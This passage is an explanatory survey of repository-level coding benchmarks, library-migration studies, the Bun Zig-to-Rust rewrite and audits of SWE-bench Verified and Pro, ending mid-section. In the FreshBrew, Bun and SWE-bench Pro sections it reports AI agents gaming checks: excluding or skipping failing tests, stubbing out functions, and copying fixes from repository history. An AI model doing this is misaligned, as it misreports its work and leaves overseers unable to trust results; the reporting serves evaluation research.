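The prompt contains the requirements in English and text versions of two diagrams in UML, a standard notation for software designs. The package diagram shows the main parts of the project and which parts import which. The class diagram lists every class with its attributes, methods and connections to other classes. For the invoice program, it would show that `ExportInvoice` inherits from `Invoice` and that `total` takes no inputs, but not how `total` works.

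Three measures apply to individual classes, functions and methods: the completion rate (the share of planned components that the model wrote), the execution pass rate (the share that ran) and the test pass rate. Two more measures apply to the whole repository. A tool called DeepWiki summarizes the requirements and design of the generated code. One person corrects this summary, and another scores from 0 to 4 how well it matches the original requirements and, separately, the original design.

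The table shows the average test pass rate for projects of different sizes. The models wrote either the whole project at once or one file at a time.

| Lines of code | Projects | Functions with dependencies | All at once | File by file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 500 | 14 | 29% | 25.5% | 21.8% |
| 500–1,000 | 17 | 63% | 7.3% | 6.3% |
| 1,000–2,000 | 20 | 55% | 16.4% | 23.9% |
| Over 2,000 | 10 | 74% | 5.8% | 13.4% |

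The paper reports that test pass rates fall from over 40% on the smallest projects to under 15% on the largest, but the 40% comes from a single model, DeepSeek-V3. On average, scores don't fall steadily with size, and models scored lower on projects of 500–1,000 lines than on projects twice as long. The shorter projects have a higher share of functions with dependencies, which may partly explain this. However, the largest projects have an even higher share, and models writing file by file scored higher on them than on the 500–1,000 group. Each group has only 10 to 20 projects, so a few unusual ones could also explain the pattern. The human scores are similar. For projects written file by file, the average score for meeting the requirements was 0.9 out of 4 in the 500–1,000 group and 2.3 in the 1,000–2,000 group.

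Models did much better with detailed designs. When Li, Deng and colleagues removed the class diagram and left only the package diagram, the average test pass rate for file-by-file generation fell from 16% to about 4%. Without the class diagram, a model has to invent most of the names that the tests use.

With the full design, 54% of errors were AssertionErrors (wrong results), whereas AttributeErrors were the most common on RealClassEval. This difference is consistent with many of those AttributeErrors coming from missing names, though the two benchmarks also use different kinds of tests.

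Still, no model averaged more than 20% across the four size groups. Knowing the names doesn't help much if the parts don't work together. In one generated project, `quantum_comm` and `entanglement_manager` imported each other, so the program couldn't start. Running the code would have revealed this immediately, but the models had no way to run it.

RealBench also tests a strategy it calls retrieval-augmented generation, which did slightly worse than writing file by file without retrieval. This isn't evidence against retrieval from a working project, because the strategy retrieves files that the model has just written for the same task, and these may contain mistakes. RealBench also found that models tended to merge the retrieved code into the new file, which broke the planned structure.

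### PolyCodeEval: four levels from the same projects

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *PolyCodeEval*, took 58 open-source projects in Python, Java, JavaScript, Go and C++ and made 2,590 tasks from them. The tasks have four levels, which the invoice program can illustrate:

- **L0 (58 tasks):** The model gets a written specification of the invoice program and builds the whole repository in an empty folder.
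- **L1 (58 tasks):** The model also gets a skeleton of the repository, with its files, classes, function names and settings but no working code.
- **L2 (150 tasks):** The rest of the repository is intact, and the model fills in one file from its skeleton.
- **L3 (2,324 tasks):** The model writes a single function, such as `total`, from its name, inputs and description.

The table gives the share of tasks where the code built and passed every test. The agents were Codex for GPT-5.4 and Claude Code for Claude Sonnet 4.6. ChatDev coordinates design, coding and testing through a series of chats between model-run roles. HCP and AlignCoder are automatic retrieval systems like RepoCoder.

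| Level | Set-up | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek-V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | ChatDev | 12.1% | 17.2% | – |
| L0 | Agent | 20.7% | 22.4% | – |
| L1 | Agent | 29.3% | 31.0% | – |
| L2 | Prompt only | 55.3% | 57.3% | – |
| L2 | Agent | 76.7% | 56.7% | – |
| L3 | Prompt only | 48.8% | 40.4% | 50.7% |
| L3 | AlignCoder | 50.3% | 59.4% | 36.7% |
| L3 | HCP | 68.9% | 43.2% | 56.0% |
| L3 | RepoCoder | 71.7% | 58.7% | 65.9% |

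PolyCodeEval uses the same projects at every level, which makes comparisons between levels more informative than comparing HumanEval with RealClassEval. Those two differ in subject matter, code length, descriptions and tests, and any of these could cause a difference in scores. Yang and colleagues also confirmed that the original code passes the tests for all 2,590 tasks, which isn't the case for DevEval.

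The levels still differ in more than size. C++ accounts for 36% of the L3 tasks but only 19% of the projects. The tests at L0 and L1 check only the program's external behavior, while those at L2 and L3 include the project's internal tests. Getting every detail of a 2,500-line program right is also a much stricter requirement than getting one function right. At L0, Claude Code's successful builds passed 91% of their tests on average, but only 22% of all its attempts passed every test.

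Comparisons within a level are easier to interpret because the tasks and tests are identical. At L3, retrieval with RepoCoder raised GPT-5.4's score by 23 points. The two newer, more elaborate retrieval systems did worse than RepoCoder with the same model, and AlignCoder barely improved on the prompt alone. At L2, Codex beat a single prompt to the same model by 21 points. That gain may come from reading the repository, using tools to check the work, or both. Yang and colleagues didn't test them separately.

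Claude Code did no better than a single prompt at L2. On 20 of the 150 tasks it crashed, exceeded the ten-minute limit or otherwise produced nothing to test. Excluding those tasks would raise its score to about 65%, although they may have been harder than average. On other tasks it stopped before finishing the file or misread the project code it had found and called methods that didn't exist.

The skeleton at L1 helped each agent complete five more projects than at L0, where agents start from an empty folder, but fewer projects built successfully. Claude Code's build rate fell from 74% to 62%. Like a programmer joining an existing project, an agent given a skeleton has to fit its code to a structure it didn't choose.

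Yang and colleagues also compared results on 1,891 functions that appear at both L2, where the model writes the whole file, and L3, where it writes only the function. GPT-5.4's success rate on these functions was 50.1% at L3 and 55.0% at L2, while Sonnet 4.6's was 40.2% at L3 and 51.6% at L2. The researchers attribute the gains to the related code in the file. But the models had to write most of that code themselves, and the L2 prompt also included the file's skeleton and a description of each missing function. This extra information could explain much of the gain.

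The benefit of retrieval varied by language. With RepoCoder, GPT-5.4's L3 score rose from 33% to 65% in Java and from 52% to 79% in C++, but stayed at about 42% in Python. RRR also helped much more in Java than in Python on RepoClassBench. One likely reason is that a wrong name in Java or C++ stops the program from compiling, so looking up the right name can turn a complete failure into a pass. Functions that built passed over 99% of their tests in Java, with or without retrieval, but only about 85% in Python, where more of the failures came from incorrect behavior. The L3 prompt also includes some information about related code, which leaves less for retrieval to add than on DevEval.

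PolyCodeEval's scores depend partly on text and tests that a language model wrote. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the task descriptions after reading the original code, so the descriptions may reveal details that a programmer's request would leave out. It also wrote extra tests for projects whose own tests were thin, which raised average line coverage from 80% to 94%. Yang and colleagues kept these tests if the original code passed them, so working code that differs from the original may still fail some of them, as it could with RealClassEval's generated tests. The projects are public, and 18 of them come from earlier benchmarks, so the models may have seen some of the answers in training.

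Retrieval was also expensive. Running GPT-5.4 on all the L3 tasks cost $46 with the prompt alone and $370 with RepoCoder, which used ten times as many tokens (the fragments of text that models process). At L2, Codex cost $29, compared with $13 for a single prompt.

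## Library versions, frameworks and legacy code

A model that can see every file in a project can still write code that doesn't run there. If an invoice program makes its PDFs with a library, the project's files show which library it uses, but the library's own code is usually stored elsewhere, and its functions change between versions. Frameworks have their own rules, and old projects depend on decisions that their programmers never wrote down. According to *Toward Executable Repository-Level Code Generation via Environment Alignment* (2026), code runs only if it works with the installed library versions and refers correctly to the rest of the project. Retrieval systems such as RepoCoder help mainly with the second requirement. HumanEval and MBPP hardly test either, because their problems need little beyond what comes with Python.

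### One library, two versions

*GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) contains 328 short Python tasks, each of which names a library and a version of it. The tasks draw on documented breaking changes, which stop older code from working, in releases of 26 libraries from 2014 to 2023. Creating them took more than 350 hours. Each task's hidden tests run with the named version installed.

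In one task, the model must draw a violin plot, a chart of how values are spread out, with a smoothing factor of 1.5 in version 0.13.0 of the seaborn library.

```python
# What GPT-4o mini wrote
sns.violinplot(x="x", y="y", data=data, bw=1.5)

# What suits version 0.13.0
sns.violinplot(x="x", y="y", data=data, bw_adjust=1.5)
```

In earlier versions of Seaborn, the setting was called `bw`. The developers then replaced it with `bw_method` and `bw_adjust`, so GPT-4o mini's answer, which used `bw`, failed the test.

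Most of the models had probably seen code for both versions, because Misra and colleagues deliberately chose releases from before the models' training ended. The difficulty is in picking the right one. In a single pass, the best models of early 2025 got about half of the tasks right. The researchers then tried giving them documentation, which a program retrieved for each task, or the error from one visible test after a failed attempt:

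| Model | Single pass | With documentation | After seeing an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 48.8% | 56.1% | 65.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.0% | 56.7% | 61.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.5% | 58.5% | 63.4% |
| Grok 3 | 48.2% | 54.3% | 67.1% |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 43.6% | 52.4% | 61.3% |

Error messages helped every model in the table more than documentation did. The comparison slightly understates the value of documentation, because the search found only about half of the relevant pages. It may also overstate the value of error messages. In the violin plot task, for example, the message nearly gives the answer by warning against `bw` and naming the two settings to use instead. Some of the repairs also worked only for the visible test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 7 points higher on the visible tests than on the hidden ones before the repairs, and 10 points higher afterwards.

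Agents also did better when they could run their code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 41.7% of the tasks as an agent with web search, and 55.3% when it could also run its code with the right libraries installed. An agent in late 2026 would normally look up the installed library version and run the code it writes, so the single-pass scores are a poor guide to how well it would perform.

### Several libraries at once

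Real projects use many libraries, and their versions have to work together. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Environment-Aware Code Generation*, built the VersiBCB benchmark around this problem. They took tasks from BigCodeBench, an existing benchmark of Python functions that call popular libraries, and tried newer and older library versions until the reference solution broke. An AI agent then repaired the solution and its tests for those versions. The benchmark covers 36 libraries in 601 combinations of versions.

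Models need to be able to write code for older library versions because many projects are stuck on them. For example, the transformers library, which programmers use to run language models, has a method named `push_to_hub` in version 4.36.2. In version 4.8.0, that method is either missing or works differently, so a model that writes up-to-date code will use it incorrectly.

In VersiBCB's generation tasks, the model gets a description and a list of library versions and writes the code from scratch. In the migration tasks, it also gets code that works with a different set of versions. DeepSeek-V3 scored 23.9% on generation and 66.2% on migration, compared with 88.4% on HumanEval+. VersiBCB's tasks also involve more libraries and longer instructions, so versions can't explain the whole drop from 88% to 24%. The difference between generation and migration is more informative. In migration, the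 existing code already shows what the function should do and how, so the model is left to find the parts that don't work with the required versions.

Across five models, HumanEval+ scores correlated strongly with generation scores (0.93) but barely with migration scores (0.10). GitChameleon scores had a similarly weak correlation (0.13) with scores on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming contest problems, but a stronger one (0.68) with scores on SWE-bench, which uses real bug reports. These samples of models are small, but they suggest that skill at self-contained puzzles is a poor guide to skill at updating existing code.

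Code can pass its tests and still be out of date, because libraries often keep functions working for a while after deprecating them, or marking them for removal. Wu and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on 82 migration tasks where a deprecated function would still work. It scored 64.6% when they accepted deprecated functions and 42.7% when they didn't, so about a third of its working programs would probably break after some future update.

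Documentation gave this model only 2 more correct answers on 335 generation tasks. One task asked for skewness and kurtosis, but the model calculated skewness twice, apparently because it had copied the retrieved example. The larger models in GitChameleon made much better use of documentation.

### Upgrading old Java projects

Two benchmarks test migration on whole projects by asking agents to move Java 8 code, which many companies still run, to Java 17. This usually means updating libraries and frameworks too. Version 3.0 of Spring Boot, a framework that thousands of businesses use, requires Java 17, while some older libraries don't work with it. New releases of Java libraries also often break existing code. *FreshBrew* (May, Misra and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier analysis of more than 22,000 Java packages, in which about a third of releases contained at least one breaking change.

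*MigrationBench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is the larger benchmark, with 5,102 projects. Most of its experiments use 300 that the researchers chose for their size and difficulty. A "minimal" migration succeeds if the project builds and passes its tests on Java 17, its compiled files are Java 17 files, the tests keep their names, and at least as many tests run as before. A "maximal" migration must also move the project's libraries to their latest major versions as of November 2024.

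| Set-up | Minimal | Maximal |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRewrite, a tool that applies fixed rules | 16.3% | 2.0% |
| Agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.7% | 15.3% |
| Same agent, told to update the libraries | – | 45.7% |
| Same agent, also able to look up versions | – | 53.3% |

Most of the improvement in the last column came from making library updates part of the task. The first agent's instructions didn't mention libraries, so 15.3% is a poor measure of its ability to update them. GLM-5, an open model from 2026, scored 45.3% when a program updated the version numbers first and the agent fixed whatever broke. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 53.3% with the same method, and 72.8% on a sample of ordinary projects from the full set.

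When Liu and colleagues required only that the code compile, the minimal success rate rose from 71.7% to 97.7%. Roughly a quarter of the projects therefore compiled on Java 17 but did not meet the test requirements.

Even the stricter figure may be too high. Half of the 300 projects have fewer than nine tests, although the median project has more than 7,000 lines of code. The researchers point out that if no test runs a line, passing the tests shows only that the line compiles.

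### Passing the build without doing the work

FreshBrew puts more weight on the quality of the tests. May and colleagues started with the 30,000 most popular Java projects on GitHub that use Maven, a tool for building Java software. They kept projects that worked on Java 8 but not on Java 17 and whose tests ran at least half of the code. Of these, 228 had suitable licences. To succeed, an agent must make the project compile, pass all the original tests, and keep test coverage (the share of lines that the tests run) within 5 percentage points of the original.

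The best agent used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model. Of the 228 projects, 79.8% compiled, 63.2% also passed their tests, and 52.3% also kept their coverage. About one in six of the migrations that passed the tests therefore failed the coverage check. The paper describes three cases in detail:

- **DaisyDiff:** Two tests failed on Java 17. Gemini 2.5 Flash edited the project's settings so that the build left those tests out.
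- **native-lib-loader:** One test relied on the way Java 8 happened to load code, which Java's specification never promised and which changed in Java 9. GPT-4.1 added a condition that made the test skip itself on newer versions.
- **ddd-leaven-v2:** This shop application uses Spring, a framework that creates a program's components and connects them. After o3-mini upgraded it, Spring couldn't find the component that tracks shipments. The application caught the error and wrote it to a log, so the test still passed, and o3-mini stopped there.

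The first two agents disabled the check. The third seems to have made an ordinary mistake by trusting a test that was too weak to catch the problem. All three projects built successfully.

MigrationBench's rules would probably catch the first case, because fewer tests would run. They might well miss the second, in which the test keeps its name and still starts. FreshBrew's coverage rule can also miss cheating. In a review of 50 attempts, the researchers found many cases of cheating in which coverage fell by less than 5 points, but they couldn't tell these apart from honest changes by coverage alone.

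### Bun and GitHub Copilot

Despite the poor Java results, AI agents have helped migrate a much larger program. In May 2026, Jarred Sumner and a team of AI agents moved all of Bun, a popular tool for running and building JavaScript programs, from Zig to Rust. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. The job took 11 days, and at the end Bun passed its entire test suite on all six platforms it supports, with no tests skipped or deleted.

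Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes how agents rewrote Bun from Zig to Rust. Bun's tests are written in TypeScript, so the same tests could check both versions. The roughly 60,000 tests make more than a million individual checks. The agents also had the original code to copy. Sumner asked for a close translation that kept Bun's structure, with any tidying up left until later.

Sumner and Claude spent about three hours writing a guide to how each pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust, and Sumner had the agents try it on three files before starting on the other 1,445. Two other copies of Claude reviewed each piece of new code, seeing only the change and under instructions to find reasons it was wrong. About 64 copies of Claude worked at once. Writing the code took only about two days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite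 with AI?*, and most of the remaining time went on getting it to compile and pass the tests.

At first, the agents took shortcuts like those in FreshBrew. Faced with about 16,000 compiler errors, they replaced some of the faulty functions with empty ones. Sumner noticed this while reading their output and told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a long comment to justify it. A few hours later, the agents had stopped taking these shortcuts. Sumner also checked by hand that the tests were really running before merging the new code.

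The work cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year, and says that in practice the team would never have done it.

By July, users and developers had found 19 bugs that the rewrite introduced, all since fixed. Most came from lines that look the same in both languages but behave differently. Here is one in simplified form:

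```text
Zig:   assert(insertStale(file) == index)
Rust:  debug_assert!(insert_stale(file) == index)
```

Both lines add a file to a list and check the result. But Rust leaves `debug_assert!` and everything inside its brackets out of the version that users install, so the file was never added. The feature worked on the developers' machines and broke for some users. An agent also left a temporary number in place, which cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects exceeded that limit. A million checks had missed both problems. Still, 19 bugs is a small number for a program of this size, and the Rust version also fixes 128 bugs that were in the last Zig release.

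GitHub's rewrite was slower and more cautious. It moved the software that runs its Copilot agent from TypeScript to more than 800,000 lines of Rust. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that this took about 14.5 weeks. GitHub replaced the code in stages, with automated tests and human review, and kept releasing new versions throughout. The changes arrived in 128 batches averaging over 6,000 lines each, so the reviewers presumably relied heavily on the tests. In GitHub's own account, *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, Toub (2026) writes that a rewrite of this size "wasn't affordable before agents". Headlines credited one engineer and $120,000 of AI use, as Jovanović (2026) notes in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, but people also reviewed the code. Microsoft also moved Copilot Cowork from Python to Rust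 while people were using it, according to Jaloza (2026) in *Lessons from building Copilot Cowork*.

These companies have an interest in the results, since Anthropic makes Claude and has owned Bun since December 2025, and GitHub sells Copilot. Companies also rarely write about rewrites they abandoned. But the results are hard to dispute. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has run on the Rust version of Bun since June 2026, and Sumner reports that hardly anyone noticed the switch.

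### What separates the successes from the failures

Code size alone doesn't explain the difference. GitChameleon's tasks are a few lines long, but good models failed half of them when they had no way to check their work. Bun is more than 70 times as long as the median MigrationBench project.

The Java benchmarks give mixed evidence on whether larger projects are harder to migrate. In FreshBrew, every model did worse on projects with more code, more libraries and more tests. In MigrationBench, the 46 projects on which the first agent achieved a maximal migration averaged about 23,800 lines, and the 254 failures averaged 22,100, or about 15,000 without one project of 1.8 million lines. The successes and failures differed much more in their number of modules, which are parts of a project that build separately. The successes averaged 2.4 modules and the failures 7.4. More modules probably mean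 more libraries to update and more places where versions can conflict.

Having an original to copy isn't enough by itself either. Every Java project came with one, along with at least some tests. Bun had far more tests, about 110 per thousand lines, compared with one or two in a typical MigrationBench project. Its creator also watched the agents for 11 days, and Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, called the process "an extremely sophisticated piece of agentic engineering". The Java agents worked alone and had to stop after 80 or 100 steps. Sumner's bill comes to about 31 cents per line of Zig. At that rate, the median MigrationBench project would have a budget of about $2,300, presumably far more than 80 steps cost.

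Sumner also used a much stronger model than any in the Java experiments, an early version of Claude Fable 5. Nobody has published a run of the Bun rewrite with a 2025 model, or with a tenth of the tests, so it is impossible to say how much the model and the tests each contributed. The tasks differed too, since Sumner's agents kept Bun's existing C and C++ libraries, while a maximal Java migration requires adapting to new versions of many libraries at once.

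Evidence beyond the comparison with Bun also supports the view that checking is the most important factor. In GitChameleon, the same models scored 11 to 19 points higher on the same tasks after seeing an error. In FreshBrew and MigrationBench, loosening the check made agents look much better without improving their work. In the Bun rewrite, the tests didn't cover the bugs that got through. A good check lets an agent find its own mistakes and lets people know whether to believe the result. Agents still need supervision, since those in both FreshBrew and the Bun rewrite tried to get around their checks.

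Age probably matters mostly because older code tends to have few tests and its original developers have often left. This is true of many old systems in banks and governments, whereas Bun dates from 2021 and its creator, Jarred Sumner, still works on it. In *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer*, van Deursen had such old systems in mind when responding to a Microsoft job advertisement whose goal was "1 engineer, 1 month, 1 million lines of code", and called it dangerously naive to suggest that a few engineers with AI could modernise millions of lines in months. Sumner has since beaten the advertised speed, with a million new lines in 11 days, so speed is no longer a strong objection. It is still unclear whether the same approach works on code that nobody understands and few tests cover.

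A company in that position could start by adding tests, which Liu and colleagues recommend for any project with low coverage. Much of this work can be automated, because the old program still runs and a test generator can record what it does. Such tests were a weakness in RealClassEval, where they could fail a reasonable class for not matching some arbitrary detail of the original. But the goal of a migration is to match the original, including any bugs that other software relies on.

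## Real bug reports as tasks: SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro

HumanEval leaves out the rest of the project. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro address this by setting tasks in real repositories and letting an agent read and run everything. AI companies have routinely quoted scores on these benchmarks when launching new models. In 2026, OpenAI audited both benchmarks and advised against using either. Some of the tests reject correct code, others accept incomplete code, and models had seen some of the answers in training.

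### How a bug report becomes a task

On GitHub, people report a bug or ask for a feature by opening an issue. A programmer then submits a pull request, a proposed set of changes that often includes new tests as well as new code. The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, contains 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects, each built from an issue and its pull request. More than half of the tasks come from two projects. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, lists 850 from the web framework Django and 386 from the mathematics library SymPy.

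One Django issue pointed out that a username could end in a line break. Django checks usernames against a pattern of allowed characters, and the fix changed the end of that pattern in two places:

```python
regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+$'     # before
regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+\Z'    # after
```

In Python, `$` matches at the end of a text and also just before a final line break, so the name "alice" followed by a line break passed the check. `\Z` matches only at the very end.

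To make a task from this, the benchmark's makers split the pull request in two. The code became the reference solution and the tests became the hidden tests. The agent gets the text of the issue and the repository as it was before the fix. When the agent has finished, grading works like this:

1. A program applies the agent's changes to the old repository and adds the hidden tests.
2. It runs the tests that failed before the human fix and passed after it. Here, such a test would try a username with a line break at the end and expect Django to reject it.
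3. It runs regression tests, which passed both before and after the human fix. These catch an agent that has broken something else, for example by rejecting ordinary usernames.
4. The agent solves the task only if every test passes.

An agent that left the pattern alone and added a separate check for line breaks would also pass a test like the one in step 2. The issue describes the faulty behaviour exactly, and the test needs to check only that behaviour.

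Many issues are vaguer, and tests often check more than behaviour. OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, three to a task, and kept 500 that seemed fair, which it released in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified.

Verified has received most of the attention since then, although its tasks are often small. Of its 500 tasks, 161 need changes to only one or two lines (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025, *SWE-Bench Pro*). Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, considered Verified one of the best public tests of coding agents, but thought it was limited by its focus on simple bug fixes in familiar open-source projects.

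### The first audit: SWE-bench Verified

By early 2026, progress on Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the remaining failures reflected the models' limitations or flaws in the benchmark.

The audit covered 138 tasks that o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, did not solve consistently over 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every flaw they reported. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138:

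| Flaw | Share of the 138 | Tasks (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand a particular implementation | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check behaviour that the description leaves out | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 tasks in Verified and found 82 flawed, which is 59.4% of the audited tasks and 16.4% of the full set. The 59.4% rate can't be applied to the whole benchmark because OpenAI chose tasks that a good model kept failing, and tasks with unfair tests are much more likely to be in that group. The true share of flawed tasks in the full set may be higher than 16.4%, since OpenAI didn't audit the other 362.

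A task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, shows how a test can be too strict. Pylint includes a program called pyreverse, which draws diagrams of a project's classes. Python programmers can add type hints to their code, such as `a: str` to say that `a` should be text. A user complained that pyreverse ignored these hints and asked to see something like `a : String` in the diagram.

The programmer who fixed this put part of the work into a new function named `get_annotation`. The hidden tests import that function by name:

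```python
from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node
```

The name `get_annotation` doesn't appear in the issue. An agent might write the same logic in a function named `read_type_hint`, or add it to an existing function. The diagrams would be correct, but the test file's import of `get_annotation` would raise an ImportError before any of its tests ran.

The models in the RealClassEval experiments had a similar problem with attribute names, but they couldn't see the project. Here repository context can't fix the failure, because the agent can read every file and still not find the name of a function that nobody had written yet.

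A SymPy task is an example of the second flaw. The original pull request fixed three issues with `nthroot_mod`, a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic. The task description came from only one of those issues, but the tests cover all three. OpenAI's models often fixed the described bug but failed the tests for the other two.

### Answers in the training data

Repository tasks are at least as exposed to leaks as HumanEval, because the code, the discussion of the bug, the fix and the release notes are all public.

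To look for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task in Verified. GPT-5 could vary its approach over 15 turns, and OpenAI also checked whether it had given the answer away. All three models could reproduce the original fix, or the exact wording of the task description, for at least some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the username fix, including the line numbers, from little more than the task's ID.

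OpenAI didn't publish how many tasks the models remembered, so this experiment can't show how far contamination raised their scores. A model that can recite a fix also didn't necessarily rely on that memory to solve the task. It might well have found a two-character change to a pattern, for example, without having seen it before.

Tasks that are nearly impossible to solve honestly provide better evidence. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had put in this category. One of them, from Django, has tests that require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the description doesn't clearly specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that Django had added `edit_only` around version 4.1 or 4.2. The model had evidently learned this in training and used it to guess what the hidden tests would require.

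Later scores also support this. If no model could pass the 82 flawed tasks, the highest possible score on Verified would be 83.6%. By June 2026, Claude Mythos 5 had reached 95.5%, according to developer-reported scores collected by R&D World (2026). It failed about 22 tasks, so it must have passed at least about 60 of the 82.

Models probably passed some of these tasks from memory. But a strong model may also guess a function's name from how the project names its other functions, and some of the flaws may be less serious than the engineers thought. Any score above 83.6% must include tasks that OpenAI's reviewers considered unfair. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores and advised other developers to do the same. It recommended SWE-bench Pro until a better benchmark was available.

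### SWE-bench Pro

Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI models, released SWE-bench Pro in September 2025. It has 1,865 tasks in three sets:

| Set | Tasks | Projects | Who can see the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 open-source | Anyone |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 other open-source | Scale only |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 from start-ups | Scale only, though it publishes scores |

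Nearly every Pro score that companies quote is for the 731 public tasks. These cover Go, JavaScript and TypeScript as well as Python, and require much larger changes than the tasks in Verified. Deng and colleagues left out changes of fewer than 10 lines, and the average reference solution changes 107 lines across four files.

Scale tried to fix both of Verified's main problems. To limit contamination, it took the public tasks from projects with copyleft licences, which oblige anyone who distributes a modified version to share the source code. The legal risk is meant to deter AI companies from training on this code, but they still can because it is online. The deterrent may have worked to some extent. When OpenAI ran its contamination check on Pro in February 2026, it found fewer and milder cases than in Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory.

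To deal with problems like `get_annotation`, people rewrote each description and added a list of requirements, along with the names of any new functions that the tests use. One task concerns Open Library, the Internet Archive's catalogue of books. The request is to look a book up on Google Books when Amazon has no data for it. The requirements then say, among other things, that:

- one function must have the name `stage_from_google_books`
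- if Google returns more than one match, the program must log a warning and skip the book
- the program must store at least ten fields, from the title to the number of pages.

Without these additions, GPT-5's solve rate on the public tasks fell from 25.9% to 8.4%, and Claude Opus 4.1's fell from 22.7% to 8.2%. Deng and colleagues conclude that the tests reject many valid solutions when the extra detail is missing.

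That is surely part of the explanation, but the requirements also make the task easier. A programmer who gets only the bare request has to realise that Google might return two matches and decide what to do about it, while an agent with the full list only has to follow instructions. The experiment can't show how much of the difference comes from each. It does reveal a trade-off, because adding detail to a description to make the tests fair also makes the task more like a self-contained one.

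### The second audit: SWE-bench Pro

The best models' scores on the public set of SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026).

Better models account for only part of that rise. The first figure matches GPT-5's score at launch, when Deng and colleagues limited each attempt to 50 steps and $2. With looser limits, Claude Sonnet 4 went from 17.6% to 42.7% and GPT-5 from 25.9% to 41.8%. The 80.3% matches Anthropic's figure for Mythos 5, from its own set-up. Models that existed when Pro came out could therefore score 42.7%, and the rise from there to 80.3% is about 38 points rather than 57, which is still very fast.

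OpenAI's second audit started with an automatic filter that flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks, based on their descriptions, their tests and how models had done on them. OpenAI then had the flagged tasks reviewed in two ways. In one review, AI agents investigated each task inside its repository, running tests and reading nearby code, and a researcher made the final decision. This review classified 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five engineers reviewed each task, and they judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI's summary figure of about 30% lies between the two.

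As with Verified, some tests required details that the descriptions left out. A few descriptions were misleading. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example from Open Library in which the description specifies one space but the hidden test requires two, so an agent that follows the description exactly will fail.

The audit also found the opposite problem, tests that check too little, so an incomplete solution can pass. The agents judged this to be the main flaw in 4.1% of the benchmark, and the engineers in 9.4%.

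OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of Pro and didn't name a replacement. It had a reason to dislike the benchmark, since GPT-5.5 scores 58.6% on Pro in R&D World's table, well behind Anthropic's best models. *双标?! 刚被 Grok4.5 反超，OpenAI 立刻推翻自己曾经主推的 AI 编码基准* (2026), on the Chinese news site 新浪网, reported that critics accused OpenAI of changing the exam after losing, because xAI's Grok 4.5 had just overtaken it on Pro.

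Although the timing looks bad, other people had found serious problems with Pro months earlier. Just after OpenAI first recommended it in February, an independent programmer used Claude to audit 100 random tasks and found many whose tests hardly checked the requested feature. One task, from the internet forum software NodeBB, requires a way to register with an invitation and no email address, but its tests all supply an email address. In another audit, of the full public set, 15–24% of the tasks were judged unsolvable.

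Scale AI doesn't seem to have responded publicly to any of this. In October 2026, Scale Labs' official *SWE-Bench Pro* page still didn't mention OpenAI's audit.

### Fixes left in the project's history

Agents can also cheat on these benchmarks without having memorized the fix. Each task starts from the repository as it was just before the fix. If the task's creators reset only the files, the later versions remain in the repository's history, and an agent can look up the fix with a single command. It might also download the current version of the project from GitHub.

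The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) found agents doing both on Pro. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, CAIS describes hiding the history, blocking GitHub and rerunning several models. With OpenAI's own agent program, Codex, GPT-5.4 scored 54.7%, compared with the 57.7% OpenAI had reported. Two smaller versions of GPT-5.4 scored 0.3 and 3.7 points below OpenAI's figures. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7%, slightly above the 53.4% Anthropic had reported, though with a different agent program.

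So copying doesn't seem to have inflated those scores by much, though the models date from 2025 and early 2026, and CAIS warns that stronger ones may find ways around its precautions. The choice of agent program mattered more than copying. When CAIS replaced Codex with a plain terminal, GPT-5.4 mini's score fell from 50.7% to 38.3%.

Artificial Analysis, an independent AI testing firm, replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE in its coding index in June 2026 because some models had copied fixes from the repositories' history. According to The Decoder, this change alone raised Codex with GPT-5.5 from 65 points to 76 and moved it ahead of Claude Code with Opus 4.8.

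### Do the flaws raise scores or lower them?

The flaws don't all work in the same direction:

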